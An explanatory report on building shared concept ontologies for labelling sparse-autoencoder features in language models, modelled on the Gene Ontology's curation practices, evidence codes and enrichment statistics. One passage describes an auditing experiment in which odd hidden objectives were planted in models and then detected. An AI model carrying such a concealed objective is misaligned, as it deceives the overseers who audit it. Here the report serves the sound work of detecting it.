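# Shared Concept Ontologies for Labelling the Internals of AI Models, and Their Annotation Biases

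## Model internals, labels and the case for a shared vocabulary

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by studying the numbers it computes in the process. Much of this work involves labelling parts of the network. A researcher finds a part that reacts to one kind of text and attaches a few words to it, such as "recipes" or "apologies". These labels are usually free text, and each team writes its own for each model. A shared concept ontology would replace them with one list of defined terms, arranged from general to specific, for every team to use. Biologists have had such a list for genes, the Gene Ontology, for more than twenty-five years, and they have learned where it misleads. Their record of which gene does what is more detailed for some genes than for others, for reasons that have little to do with the genes themselves.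 An annotation bias is a systematic difference of this kind between what people have recorded and what is there.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. This list is an activation vector, and in the simplest case each position in it belongs to one neuron. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is well above zero. Model internals are these activations and the parts of the network that compute them.

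*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that many neurons stand for more than one thing. For example, a single neuron in a small language model fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Their main explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. Text can have far more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons. Because only a few of these properties appear at once, training can give each one its own combination of neurons, and the combinations can overlap without much confusion. Such a combination, for example three parts of neuron 1 to four parts of neuron 2, is called a direction.

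Mixed neurons can also arise without any crowding, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. In their example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and reads four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next word. Training reduces the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right every time and guesses among three words otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two kinds of text.

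### What a sparse autoencoder does

If properties correspond to directions, somebody has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length one from the dictionary, and each f is a non-negative strength that the SAE computes from x. Training penalises both the sum's error in approximating x and the total of the strengths. The second penalty makes the strengths "sparse", meaning that most of them are zero.

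Suppose a layer has four neurons and the SAE's dictionary has eight entries. The model reads "The wizard lied to the queen", and at the last word its activation vector is (4, 11, 9, 1). With the offset at zero, the SAE rewrites the vector with three entries and leaves the other five at zero:

| Strength × entry | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), "fantasy stories" | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
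| 10 × (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), "lying" | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), "royalty" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 11 | 9 | 1 |

All three entries contribute to the second neuron's value of 11. Anyone who studied that neuron alone would see it fire for wizards, lies and queens, and would struggle to name it. The entries are easier to name. Their names, shown in quotation marks, are called labels. The SAE itself contains only numbers, so a person or, more often, another language model adds each label after reading examples of text on which the entry fires.

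Real dictionaries are much bigger, and the sums are only approximate. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They left open whether a model is in some basic sense composed of such entries or the entries are a convenient description after the fact. Two SAEs trained on the same model can also produce different entries, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to label them permanently.

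### Three meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers call these entries features, but they also use the word for two other things. A feature can be a property of the input, such as being in English. It can be the pattern of activity by which the model represents that property, such as a direction in layer 32. Or it can be an entry in an SAE's dictionary, say number 3242, which fires on English text. "The model has a feature for English" could refer to any of the three, yet each can exist without the others. For example, a text may have a property that the model does not represent, and the model may represent a property that no entry in a given SAE corresponds to. Lewis Smith of DeepMind has argued that using one word for all three is at best sloppy and at worst assumes that SAEs work, which is the point in question.

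Smith's team keeps "feature" for the first two meanings and calls the dictionary entry an "SAE latent". That usage is more careful, but this report follows the looser one common in work on labelling, in which a feature is one entry in an SAE's dictionary. A concept is the human idea that a feature may or may not match. A feature labelled "lying" is therefore a numbered entry that somebody has claimed, perhaps wrongly, matches the concept of lying.

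### Ontologies and annotations

An ontology here is a controlled vocabulary whose terms have definitions, identifiers and stated relations such as "is a subtype of". The Gene Ontology is the best-known example in biology, and its maintainers designed it to fit any species. Researchers studying the fruit fly, the mouse and yeast founded it in 1998, according to *gene ontology*, an entry from Dublin Core, which sets standards for describing data. They wanted to compare genes across species, but they used different naming conventions even though the genes' functions were often the same.

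An annotation records a claim that a particular gene carries a particular term, along with the evidence for it. In AI models, a unit would carry the term instead of a gene. A unit is anything inside a model that can receive a label: a neuron, a feature, a direction, a subspace (several directions taken together) or a circuit (several parts that jointly carry out a task). A concept library would combine the ontology with annotations that record which units in which models carry each term.

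Most terms in such a library would be mundane. Safety researchers are interested in the idea because some terms would cover safety-relevant cognition, which means internal states that bear on whether a model is safe, such as intending to deceive, pursuing a goal or recognising a test.

Suppose two teams, working without a shared library, each train an SAE on a different model, and each finds a feature that fires on passages in which someone hides the truth to harm someone else. The first team tests its feature on chat logs and scam emails and labels it "dishonesty". The second tests its feature on novels and labels it "fictional villains". The first team then discovers that strengthening its feature makes the model give false answers, and the second finds that its feature fires when users ask the model to play a role. These results are related, but nobody is likely to connect them because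 the labels differ. Another researcher who searches for "deception" may find the first feature if the search engine matches by meaning, but will probably miss the second.

Shared terms would not settle which label is right, but if both teams had to choose from the same defined terms, each would have had a reason to test the feature before choosing. They could test it with text about a lying accountant, which should activate a dishonesty feature, and text about an openly cruel king, which should activate a villain feature.

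### What a shared library promises

The case for a library is that it makes results comparable across models, lets knowledge accumulate, and allows researchers to run statistical tests on groups of units.

Comparing models takes a lot of work because labelling currently starts again with every model. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call this a growing "transparency tax". They propose labelling the features of one model well and then fitting a simple mapping from another model's activations to those features. A query built from several features on the theme of "secrets and deception" found two related units in layer 12 of a Llama model that nobody had labelled. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four small language models from different families. It kept 96.6% of the reconstruction quality of separate SAEs, measured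 by explained variance. A label written once for all four models scored about as well as labels written for separate SAEs, though that comparison covered only labels that had already passed a clarity threshold.

Both results suggest that models have enough in common for a shared term to refer to something in each of them, but neither provides the terms. The labels are still free text attached to one particular dictionary, so they don't help a team working with a different dictionary, or with a circuit instead of a feature.

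*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want results in a common schema so that software can compare them. Their example supports a shared library of evidence more than a shared vocabulary, because the two studies differed in method and agreed terms alone would not have reconciled them. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) addresses the vocabulary problem more directly, pointing out that the field has no shared formal way to state what a circuit computes or to tell when two findings are evidence for the same mechanism.

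The statistical claim is the least familiar outside biology. Suppose a library has 20,000 annotated features for one model, and 200 of them (1%) carry the term "deception" or one of its subtypes. A company retrains the model, and 300 features change markedly. By chance, about 3 of those would be deception features. If there are 15, the probability of getting that many by chance is below one in a million, and someone should look into the retraining. Biologists call this an enrichment analysis. It can't be done properly with free-text labels, because nobody knows how many of the 20,000 are about deception.

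SAE researchers already do something like this where a vocabulary exists. Some AI models take measurements of gene activity in single cells as input, so a feature in such a model corresponds to a list of genes, and biology already has terms for such lists. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) attached ontology terms to between 29% and 59% of the features in two such models. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) used enrichment tests and also asked an immunologist to judge a sample of features blind. The features were easier to interpret than neurons, but nearly half of them could not be interpreted by either method.

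The main worry about a library concerns that remainder, because a fixed vocabulary can show only what its makers thought to name. Puri and colleagues make this point about older methods that start from curated sets of concepts, which can find nothing outside the set. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of vision models, acknowledges that its matches between features and human concepts can be no better or finer-grained than the human annotations. This could be serious for safety, since the state an auditor most needs to find may be one that no human has a word for, and a report in familiar terms would make the omission hard to notice. An experiment by Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, gives the worry some support and hints at a remedy. They built shared dictionaries from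 panels of four models and trained a second dictionary on whatever the shared one failed to reconstruct in a new model. Then they planted odd hidden objectives in two new models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand and advocating Ptolemaic epicycles. In all six trials, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature of the second dictionary.

### Whether such a vocabulary exists

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a field-wide ontology for model internals, but several related projects each have some of the parts of one.

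Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, is the closest thing to a common registry. It lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions, and gives each its own link. But its labels are free text. According to its documentation, language models write them, and users can vote on them or add their own. Users can search by similarity of meaning, which helps with synonyms, but the site does not advertise a controlled vocabulary. Posts on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, up to 15 October 2026 announce new tools and SAEs.

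Other projects have a hierarchy or a catalogue. *TaxoSAE* (2026) builds "is a" relations into the SAE during training, but its taxonomies have only three levels, with at most 18 terms in the lowest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) classifies published studies by how they build their dictionaries, what they do with the features and what they evaluate. *Modelpedia* (2026) is a searchable catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models, which a language model extracted from conference papers. It tags each finding as observational, correlational or interventional, much as a library would have to tag its annotations. But its entries describe how whole models behave, under headings such as "failure mode" or "shortcut", and do not record which unit carries which concept.

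*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from features to ontologies, using SAE features to match terms in one vocabulary to terms in another. Each method's score is the average of one divided by the rank it gave the correct match, so 1 is perfect. In matching mouse anatomy terms to human ones, features from Gemma-2-9B scored 0.886, against 0.812 for the model's raw activations and 0.734 for comparing the words themselves. About half of the correct pairs had identical names, which made the task easier. Still, a method like this might help to merge vocabularies for model internals if several laboratories each built their own.

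## How the Gene Ontology works

The Gene Ontology grew out of conversations in the late 1990s between Michael Ashburner of FlyBase, Judith Blake of Mouse Genome Informatics and Mike Cherry of the Saccharomyces Genome Database, which covers yeast. In *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a history of the period by the yeast database's staff, Cherry, Sherlock and Engel (2026) recall that the project took trust as well as technical work, because the three groups had to build something none of them would own. The groups' curators, biologists who read papers and record the findings, debated definitions on conference calls and tried out the terms on their own organisms.

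Biologists had recently compared the complete genomes of yeast and a nematode worm. For about 12% of the worm's roughly 18,000 genes, they could infer the protein's role from a similar yeast gene, according to the project's founding paper (Ashburner, Ball and colleagues, 2000). With a common vocabulary, software could copy such knowledge from organisms that are easy to experiment on to those that are not. The founders built an ontology because they decided that extending the databases' existing keyword lists would become unworkable. They required evidence for every use of a term.

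### From an experiment to a record

An annotation usually starts with a published experiment. At TAIR, a database for the plant Arabidopsis, curators work through a prioritised list of papers on genes the database has little or no information about. For each paper, the curator picks the terms that fit the result and then an evidence code that fits the method, according to TAIR's *Give GO annotation a go* (2019).

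Balakrishnan, Harris and colleagues (2013), in *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation*, print a complete record for a mouse protein called Cadps. Its full name is "Ca2+-dependent secretion activator", so a biologist would expect it to take part in exocytosis, the process by which a cell releases material through its outer membrane. A research team studied a mutant form of the gene and concluded that the protein is not involved. A curator turned that conclusion into these entries, among others:

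| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gene product | Cadps (mouse) |
| Qualifier | NOT |
| Term | exocytosis, GO:0006887 |
| Reference | the research paper's number in the PubMed index |
| Evidence code | inferred from mutant phenotype |
| Context | cultured cells; chromaffin cells of the adrenal gland |
| Date and source | 2 February 2006, Mouse Genome Informatics |

Every record needs a gene product (the protein or RNA made from a gene), a term, a reference and an evidence code. The qualifier is optional, and most records have none. Curators add the qualifier "NOT" only when users might otherwise expect the gene to have the property.

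Much of a curator's skill lies in recording only what the experiment showed. Suppose researchers predict from a protein's sequence that it attaches phosphate to three amino acids (serine, threonine and tyrosine), but their experiments demonstrate this only for the first two. The curator should use the serine/threonine term with an experimental code, and can add a second annotation covering all three with a code for sequence similarity. Balakrishnan and colleagues also tell curators to ignore speculation in a paper's discussion section, and to choose a term by its definition, not its name, since authors use names loosely.

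Sometimes even the species is unclear. One paper on nerve growth used mouse and rat cells, along with two pieces of DNA that the authors had received as gifts. The only way to establish that the sequences were human was to contact the authors.

Curators also disagree. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a study that found significant variation in a test set of annotations, which the curators' education or experience did not explain. The consortium therefore runs exercises in which curators annotate the same paper, compare their results and agree on an answer.

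### Three aspects of function

The founders divided the vocabulary into three parts, called aspects, because biologists used the word "function" for different things. Some would give the function of the protein tubulin as a chemical reaction that it carries out, and others as a structure in the cell that it helps to form. Separate aspects allow a record of both:

- **Molecular function** is what a gene product does at the molecular level. The yeast protein Cdc9p joins strands of DNA, so it has "DNA ligase activity".
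- **Cellular component** is where the gene product does it, in this case the nucleus.
- **Biological process** is the larger programme to which the activity contributes. Cdc9p contributes to several, including DNA replication and DNA repair.

The aspects need different evidence. If a mutation in a gene changes transcription (the copying of DNA into RNA), a curator can record that the gene is involved in that process. To record that the gene's product acts as a transcription factor, which is a molecular function, the curator also needs evidence of how the protein affects transcription, for example by binding to DNA.

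Similarly, if strengthening a feature makes a model give false answers, interpretability researchers learn that the feature has some influence on lying, but not what it computes. A free-text label such as "dishonesty" could refer to either the influence or the computation, and separate aspects would require the labeller to specify which.

### Relations and the upward rule

Each aspect has one most general term, its root. Every other term has at least one parent, a broader term to which a defined relation connects it. Two relations do most of the work, according to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Relations in the Gene Ontology*:

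- **is_a** means "is a subtype of". Tyrosine kinase activity is_a kinase activity. (A kinase is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules.)
- **part_of** means "is always part of". The inner mitochondrial membrane is part_of the mitochondrion, because it never exists anywhere else.

A term can have several parents. "Mitochondrion" is_a organelle and part_of the cytoplasm. In the Gene Ontology overview, "hexose biosynthetic process", the making of a type of simple sugar, has two is_a parents. They are "hexose metabolic process", since making something is a kind of metabolism, and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process", since a hexose is a kind of monosaccharide. The ontology is a directed acyclic graph, in which links run from specific to general and never form a loop. A strict tree allows only one parent per term, so the editors would have to leave out one of the hexose term's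 parents.

Because of these links, a gene annotated with a term is also annotated with every more general term above it. This is called the upward rule, or the true path rule. If a curator records that a protein has tyrosine kinase activity, software can add that it has kinase activity and catalytic activity, so a search for kinases will find the protein.

The rule fails for some other relations. A gene that regulates the breakdown of sugar does not necessarily take part in the breakdown, so annotations cannot pass up "regulates" links in the same sense. Negative annotations pass down from general terms to more specific ones. A protein without protein kinase activity cannot have protein tyrosine kinase activity, but it may still be some other kind of enzyme.

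Because software applies the rule everywhere, one bad link can produce many false annotations from correct ones. *The Gene Ontology resource* (Carbon, Douglass and colleagues, 2020) describes such a link. The editors had placed "protein citrullination", a chemical change to one part of a protein, under "citrulline biosynthetic process", which means making free citrulline. Every gene correctly annotated to the first term therefore also received a false annotation to the second, until the editors removed the link. A concept library that placed "role-play" under "deception" would contain the same kind of mistake.

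### Evidence codes

There are more than twenty evidence codes. Most users need to know four broad kinds:

| Kind | Basis | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | an experiment on the gene itself | usually a curator reads the paper |
| Inferred from ancestry | experiments on related genes, placed on a family tree | curators review the original annotation, then the whole family |
| Automatic | a computer rule, such as a match to a known sequence pattern | experts check the method but not each annotation |
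| No data | a literature search that found nothing | a curator does the search |

The experimental codes indicate the type of method used, such as directly assaying an enzyme or observing the effect of a mutation. The most comprehensive automatic method detects sequence patterns typical of a group of related proteins. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes*, curators have attached terms to each pattern, and any protein that matches it receives those terms. Users generally cannot trace such an annotation to a particular experiment.

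*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2023) warns against reading the evidence codes as a ranking with experiments at the top. A mutation's effect may only suggest what a gene does. Nobody reviews annotations from large-scale experiments one by one, whereas curators review each annotation inferred from ancestry twice. *Primer on the Gene Ontology* (Gaudet, Škunca and colleagues, 2017) noted that users assumed experimental annotations were better than automatic ones, but that nobody had yet demonstrated this. Automatic annotations tend to use general terms, which makes them less informative but less likely to be wrong.

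Experimental annotations can be wrong. Carbon and colleagues describe a check for pairs of terms that should almost never occur together, such as DNA replication and the organisation of the cell's internal skeleton. The growth factor Pdgfb had been annotated with both. When curators reread the paper behind the DNA replication annotation, they found that the researchers had measured DNA synthesis only as a sign that cells were multiplying. Pdgfb made cells multiply but did not itself replicate DNA.

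The "no data" code records that a curator searched the literature on a gene and found nothing about, for example, its molecular function. The curator then uses this code to annotate the gene to the root term "molecular function". By the upward rule, this is the least informative annotation possible, but it shows that someone has looked, whereas a gene with no annotation may be one that no curator has reached. The ontology follows the open-world assumption, under which a missing annotation means "not known" and never "false".

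### Size and turnover

The vocabulary grew about tenfold in its first fifteen years and has since begun to shrink:

| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | 4,507 |
| October 2015 | 43,835 |
| November 2022 | 43,303 |
| July 2025 | 39,906 |
| March 2026 | 38,560 |

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the editors added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total, between November 2022 and July 2025. Over the same period, the number of annotations with experimental support grew by about 14% to 1,135,364, drawn from more than 185,000 papers. These figures exclude the term "protein binding", which applies to most proteins and is therefore not very informative. The March 2026 release had 8,883,119 annotations based on all kinds of evidence, covering 1,703,116 gene products in 5,557 species (Alliance of Genome Resources,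 *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available*, 2026). Roughly one annotation in eight therefore has direct experimental support.

For years, curators who could not find a term for a new result asked for one, and the editors usually added it. This produced many terms that described an experiment more than a gene's role, such as "rubidium ion transport". Researchers use rubidium to trace the movement of potassium because it behaves similarly and is easier to work with. Rubidium has no role of its own in the body, so the editors retired the term.

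Other terms went for different reasons:

- **Duplication between aspects.** "Histone phosphorylation" was a process and "histone kinase activity" a function, but both described the same reaction.
- **Overloaded terms.** "Histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus" packed a reaction and its context into one term. Curators can now record the parts separately and link them.
- **Too much detail.** Some terms covered a single step within a chemical reaction, or a substrate that no known enzyme is specific to.
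- **Mistakes in the literature.** Seven terms mentioned interleukin-14, a molecule that researchers described in 1993. They published a correction in 1996, because they had misread the gene. The ontology did not exist until 1998, so its curators must have added the terms after the correction, and the editors removed them only in the early 2020s.

Users had complained, too, that their analyses returned long lists of nearly identical terms.

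When editors retire a term, its identifier stays in the files, marked as obsolete, often with a pointer to a replacement. Curators then try to move its annotations, which can be slow. When the editors replaced a group of terms for proteins that bind to modified histones, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. In the two years to August 2020, curators also added 13,166 papers as evidence and removed 3,272 because standards had risen, the annotations were mistaken or newer experiments contradicted the earlier interpretation. The same gene list can therefore give different results a few years later, so anyone who publishes an analysis should state which release they used.

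All this is happening more than 25 years after the Gene Ontology was founded, in a field with a fairly settled idea of what a gene is. A concept library for AI models would probably need to retire terms faster, and its funders would have to pay for curators long after the first release.

### Annotations from family trees

No laboratory will test every human gene for every function, so the consortium fills gaps by inferring functions from evolutionary relationships. Genes in different species often descend from one ancestral gene and still do the same job. *The Gene Ontology's Reference Genome Project* (2009) was an early step that brought the annotation of several species into one framework based on these relationships. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the human genome, using 6,333 gene family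 trees.

For each gene family, a curator examines the evolutionary tree along with all the experimental annotations of the family's members. The curator selects the most informative terms that do not overlap, then marks the branch where each function probably first appeared and any branch where it was later lost. Each present-day gene inherits the functions that were gained and not later lost on the path from its ancestor.

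The human gene *ATG7* belongs to a family whose common ancestor had a sulphur-related activity. On the branch leading to *ATG7*, the curators marked the loss of this activity and the gain of two others, activating Atg8 and activating Atg12, which are both small proteins. The evidence for the human gene's Atg8 activity comes from experiments in mice and yeast. Other human members of the family received different terms, and simply assigning the same function to genes with similar sequences would have missed these differences.

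The result is a set of 68,667 annotations that the consortium calls the human functionome. Only 38% of them have direct experimental evidence from the human gene itself. The rest rely on evidence from related genes, in other species or elsewhere in the human genome. Feuermann and colleagues estimated that the annotations that were new for human genes were 90% to 97% reliable.

Aleksander and colleagues report that the second version of the functionome covers 84% of human protein-coding genes, and that 47% have annotations in all three aspects. Experiments on human genes alone covered 68%. Coverage is lower for organisms further from the well-studied ones, averaging 49% for bacteria and 35% for archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

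This part of the system would be the hardest to copy. A human gene and its yeast counterpart have a common ancestor, which is a physical reason to expect them to do similar things. Two language models that different companies trained from scratch have no such ancestor. Similar training data may still give them similar features, but somebody would have to show this for each feature or find a general rule. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are a better match for the biological case.

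### Causal activity models

Standard annotations are not linked to each other. One may record that a protein is a kinase and another that a second protein controls transcription, but neither records that the first protein acts on the second. The consortium introduced causal activity models to represent such links.

The basic unit of these models is an activity, which consists of a gene product, its molecular function, the place where it acts and the process it contributes to. Arrows with defined meanings, such as "positively regulates", connect one activity to the next, and each element has its own evidence. In a simple model that Aleksander and colleagues presented in 2023, the human protein ZNF410 switches on the gene *CHD4*. The CHD4 protein helps to repress two genes for fetal haemoglobin in the cells that give rise to red blood cells. A reader could learn from separate annotations that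 ZNF410 binds DNA, but not that it helps to keep fetal haemoglobin switched off.

The number of these models rose almost fivefold in under three years, to 1,571 in July 2025. They still cover only a small part of biology. The 907 human models include 1,606 gene products, while humans have about 20,900 protein-coding genes.

The models can also expose gaps. PomBase, the database for fission yeast, joined its models into one large network and found steps for which biologists knew the activity but not the protein responsible. It also found nonessential genes in the middle of pathways that appear to be essential. The counterpart for AI models would be a record of circuits, with an annotation for each feature and evidence from an intervention for each connection.

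### Enrichment analysis

Most biologists encounter the ontology when they have a list of genes and want to know what the genes have in common. The founding paper included an informal version of this analysis. Researchers had grouped yeast genes by how their activity rose and fell across about 100 experiments, but the gene names in one group meant little to most biologists. Adding the annotations made it clear that many of these genes help proteins fold. Later software, such as *GOToolBox* (Martin, Brun and colleagues, 2004), finds terms that are over-represented in a list of genes.

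The usual test asks how often a random list would contain at least as many genes with the term as the real list does. Let *N* be the number of genes in the comparison, *K* the number that carry the term, *n* the length of the list and *k* the number of genes on the list that carry the term. The hypergeometric formula gives the probability:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ [ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) ] / C(N, n), summed from i = k to the smaller of K and n

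Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the lists in which exactly i genes carry the term, and the bottom counts all possible lists of the same length.

Suppose an organism has 20,000 genes, of which 200 carry the term "DNA repair" or one of its subtypes. The upward rule matters here, because without it the test would miss every gene with a more specific annotation. An experiment produces a list of 100 genes. Since 1% of all genes carry the term, a random list would contain one such gene on average:

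| Genes with the term in a random list of 100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% |
| 1 | 37.1% |
| 2 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 to 7 | 1.8% |
| 8 or more | 0.0007% |

If the real list contains eight, the probability of getting that many by chance is about 1 in 136,000, so the experiment probably involves DNA repair.

Two choices can weaken that conclusion. The first is how many terms to test, because software usually tests thousands at once and some will look significant by chance. A simple correction multiplies the probability by the number of tests. For the same eight genes, the result is 0.037 with 5,000 terms, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05, but 0.19 with all 25,699 process terms in the July 2025 release. Retiring redundant terms therefore makes real findings easier to detect.

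The other choice is the comparison group. Suppose the experiment could detect only the 5,000 genes that are active in a certain tissue, and 160 of those carry the term. A random list of 100 would then contain 3.2 genes with the term on average, and the probability of eight or more rises to 1.4%. The probability is higher for the same list because the first calculation included 15,000 genes that could not have appeared on it. For the same reason, someone testing a list of features from an AI model would have to exclude from the comparison group any features that never fired on the test data.

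The test also takes the annotations as given, although biologists have studied some genes far more than others. The functionome helps with this, because its curators choose a small set of distinct terms for each gene. Feuermann and colleagues found that the functionome performed better in enrichment analyses than the full set of annotations.

### What the shared vocabulary made possible

The ontology had its first major test in 2000, when researchers completed the fruit fly genome. They attached function and process terms to half of the fly's genes with little human intervention. By 2020, more than 100,000 publications had cited the ontology. It is now the standard tool for interpreting gene lists, and researchers also use it to rank genes that may cause a disease and to train AI models.

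Specialists can extend the Gene Ontology instead of starting a separate vocabulary. Fifteen laboratories that study synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, worked with the consortium to increase the number of terms for parts of the synapse from 13 to 129 and for synaptic signalling from 42 to 256. They also added more than 6,500 annotations for over 1,100 gene products, most of them from mice and the rest mainly from rats and humans. Because the new terms have parents in the existing ontology, a biologist who has never heard of the project will find its results by searching for a general term such as "synaptic signaling".

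## How labels are attached to model internals

Gene Ontology curators label a gene with terms from a fixed list, usually after reading about an experiment on it. Interpretability researchers label units in one of two ways. In closed labelling, they start with a list of concepts and look for units that match. In open labelling, a language model reads passages on which a unit fires and writes a label in its own words, without a list. Most recent work on language models uses open labelling. A concept library would still need closed labelling at some point, because every label would have to become a term on the library's list.

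### Closed labelling

The best-known early example comes from vision models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested single units in image-recognition networks against 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. They assembled a dataset called Broden from image collections in which people had marked what each region of a picture shows. The method has three steps for each unit:

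1. Run every image through the network and record where in the image the unit responds.
2. Keep only the strongest 0.5% of those responses, which picks out a few regions.
3. Compare these regions with the ones people marked for each concept.

The score for a unit and a concept is the area that both cover, divided by the area that either covers:

score = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Here M is the area the unit picks out across all the images, and L is the area people marked with the concept. Suppose lamps cover 3,000 pixels and a unit picks out 1,000 pixels, 400 of them on lamps. The combined area is 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, and labelled it with its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low enough that the unit in the example would pass with only 160 of its 1,000 pixels on lamps. They found that changing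 the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which was what they wanted to establish. The choice of threshold is a bigger concern for someone who wants to label units permanently.

Human raters then judged the labels for units that people could interpret. In the last of five layers, the raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they found 37% and 82% descriptive, because Broden had too few terms for simple colours and textures. A unit that detects something absent from the dataset cannot score well, even if its role is clear.

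One remedy is a longer list of candidate labels. Dalal (2024), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, used a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia to label 64 neurons in a scene-recognition network. For each neuron, Dalal collected the images that activated it above 80% of its maximum and those that activated it below 20%. A reasoning program then searched the hierarchy for a class that fitted the strongly activating images and excluded the others, a method called concept induction.

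Dalal tested each label on new pictures from a Google image search and confirmed it if the neuron fired for at least 80% of them. Twenty labels passed, but the rule ignored how often the neuron fired for other pictures. The neuron labelled "building" fired for 89% of building pictures and 72% of other pictures, so the label is not very informative. The "crosswalk" neuron was much more selective, firing for 89% of crosswalk pictures and 29% of others. Of the 20 labels, only "building" failed a further test of whether activations were stronger for the labelled concept.

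Having two million classes gave no obvious advantage. When GPT-4 proposed labels freely from the same image annotations, 27 passed the 80% test. The reasoning program could only use classes it could connect to objects people had annotated in the images, so most of the hierarchy probably went unused.

Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made more use of the hierarchy by linking Broden's 672 object labels to WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. A region marked "cat" then also counts as "feline", "carnivore" and "animal". Applying the Gene Ontology's upward rule to pictures in this way raised the number of available concepts to 1,177 without new annotation. These more general concepts made up over half of the matches in one of their networks. They also labelled directions by training a classifier to find the combination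 of neurons that best picks out a given concept.

Their work also shows how much a label can depend on the scoring rule. For one unit in the network ResNet-18, the overlap score ranked "house" first, followed by "shelter" and "building". Scoring by the share of the concept's area that the unit covers put "bandstand" and "pavilion" first. The overlap score is high when a concept activates the unit and little else does, while the second score is high when the concept reliably activates the unit. Both are reasonable, so a library would have to record which one its annotators used.

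### Open labelling

Early work on language models also used closed lists, usually by training classifiers to find predefined grammatical properties in the activations. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain the move to open labelling as a way to catch representations that nobody thought to list.

The standard method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, extended automatic labelling to SAE features on a much larger scale. The basic procedure is:

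1. **Explain.** A language model receives passages that activate the unit, with the activations marked, and writes a label.
2. **Simulate.** A language model receives only the label and some text, and predicts the unit's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If a is the real activation on each token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the simulation score is:

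r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0. Suppose a feature fires on "stop", but only after a word such as "don't" or "won't". Two candidate labels would do as follows on eight words of text:

| | please | don't | stop | the | bus | will | stop | here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
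| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "'stop' after a negative" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.65 |

For the broader label, the numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(56 × 150), or about 92. The correct label gets a perfect score even though it predicts 10 instead of 8, because correlation does not depend on scale.

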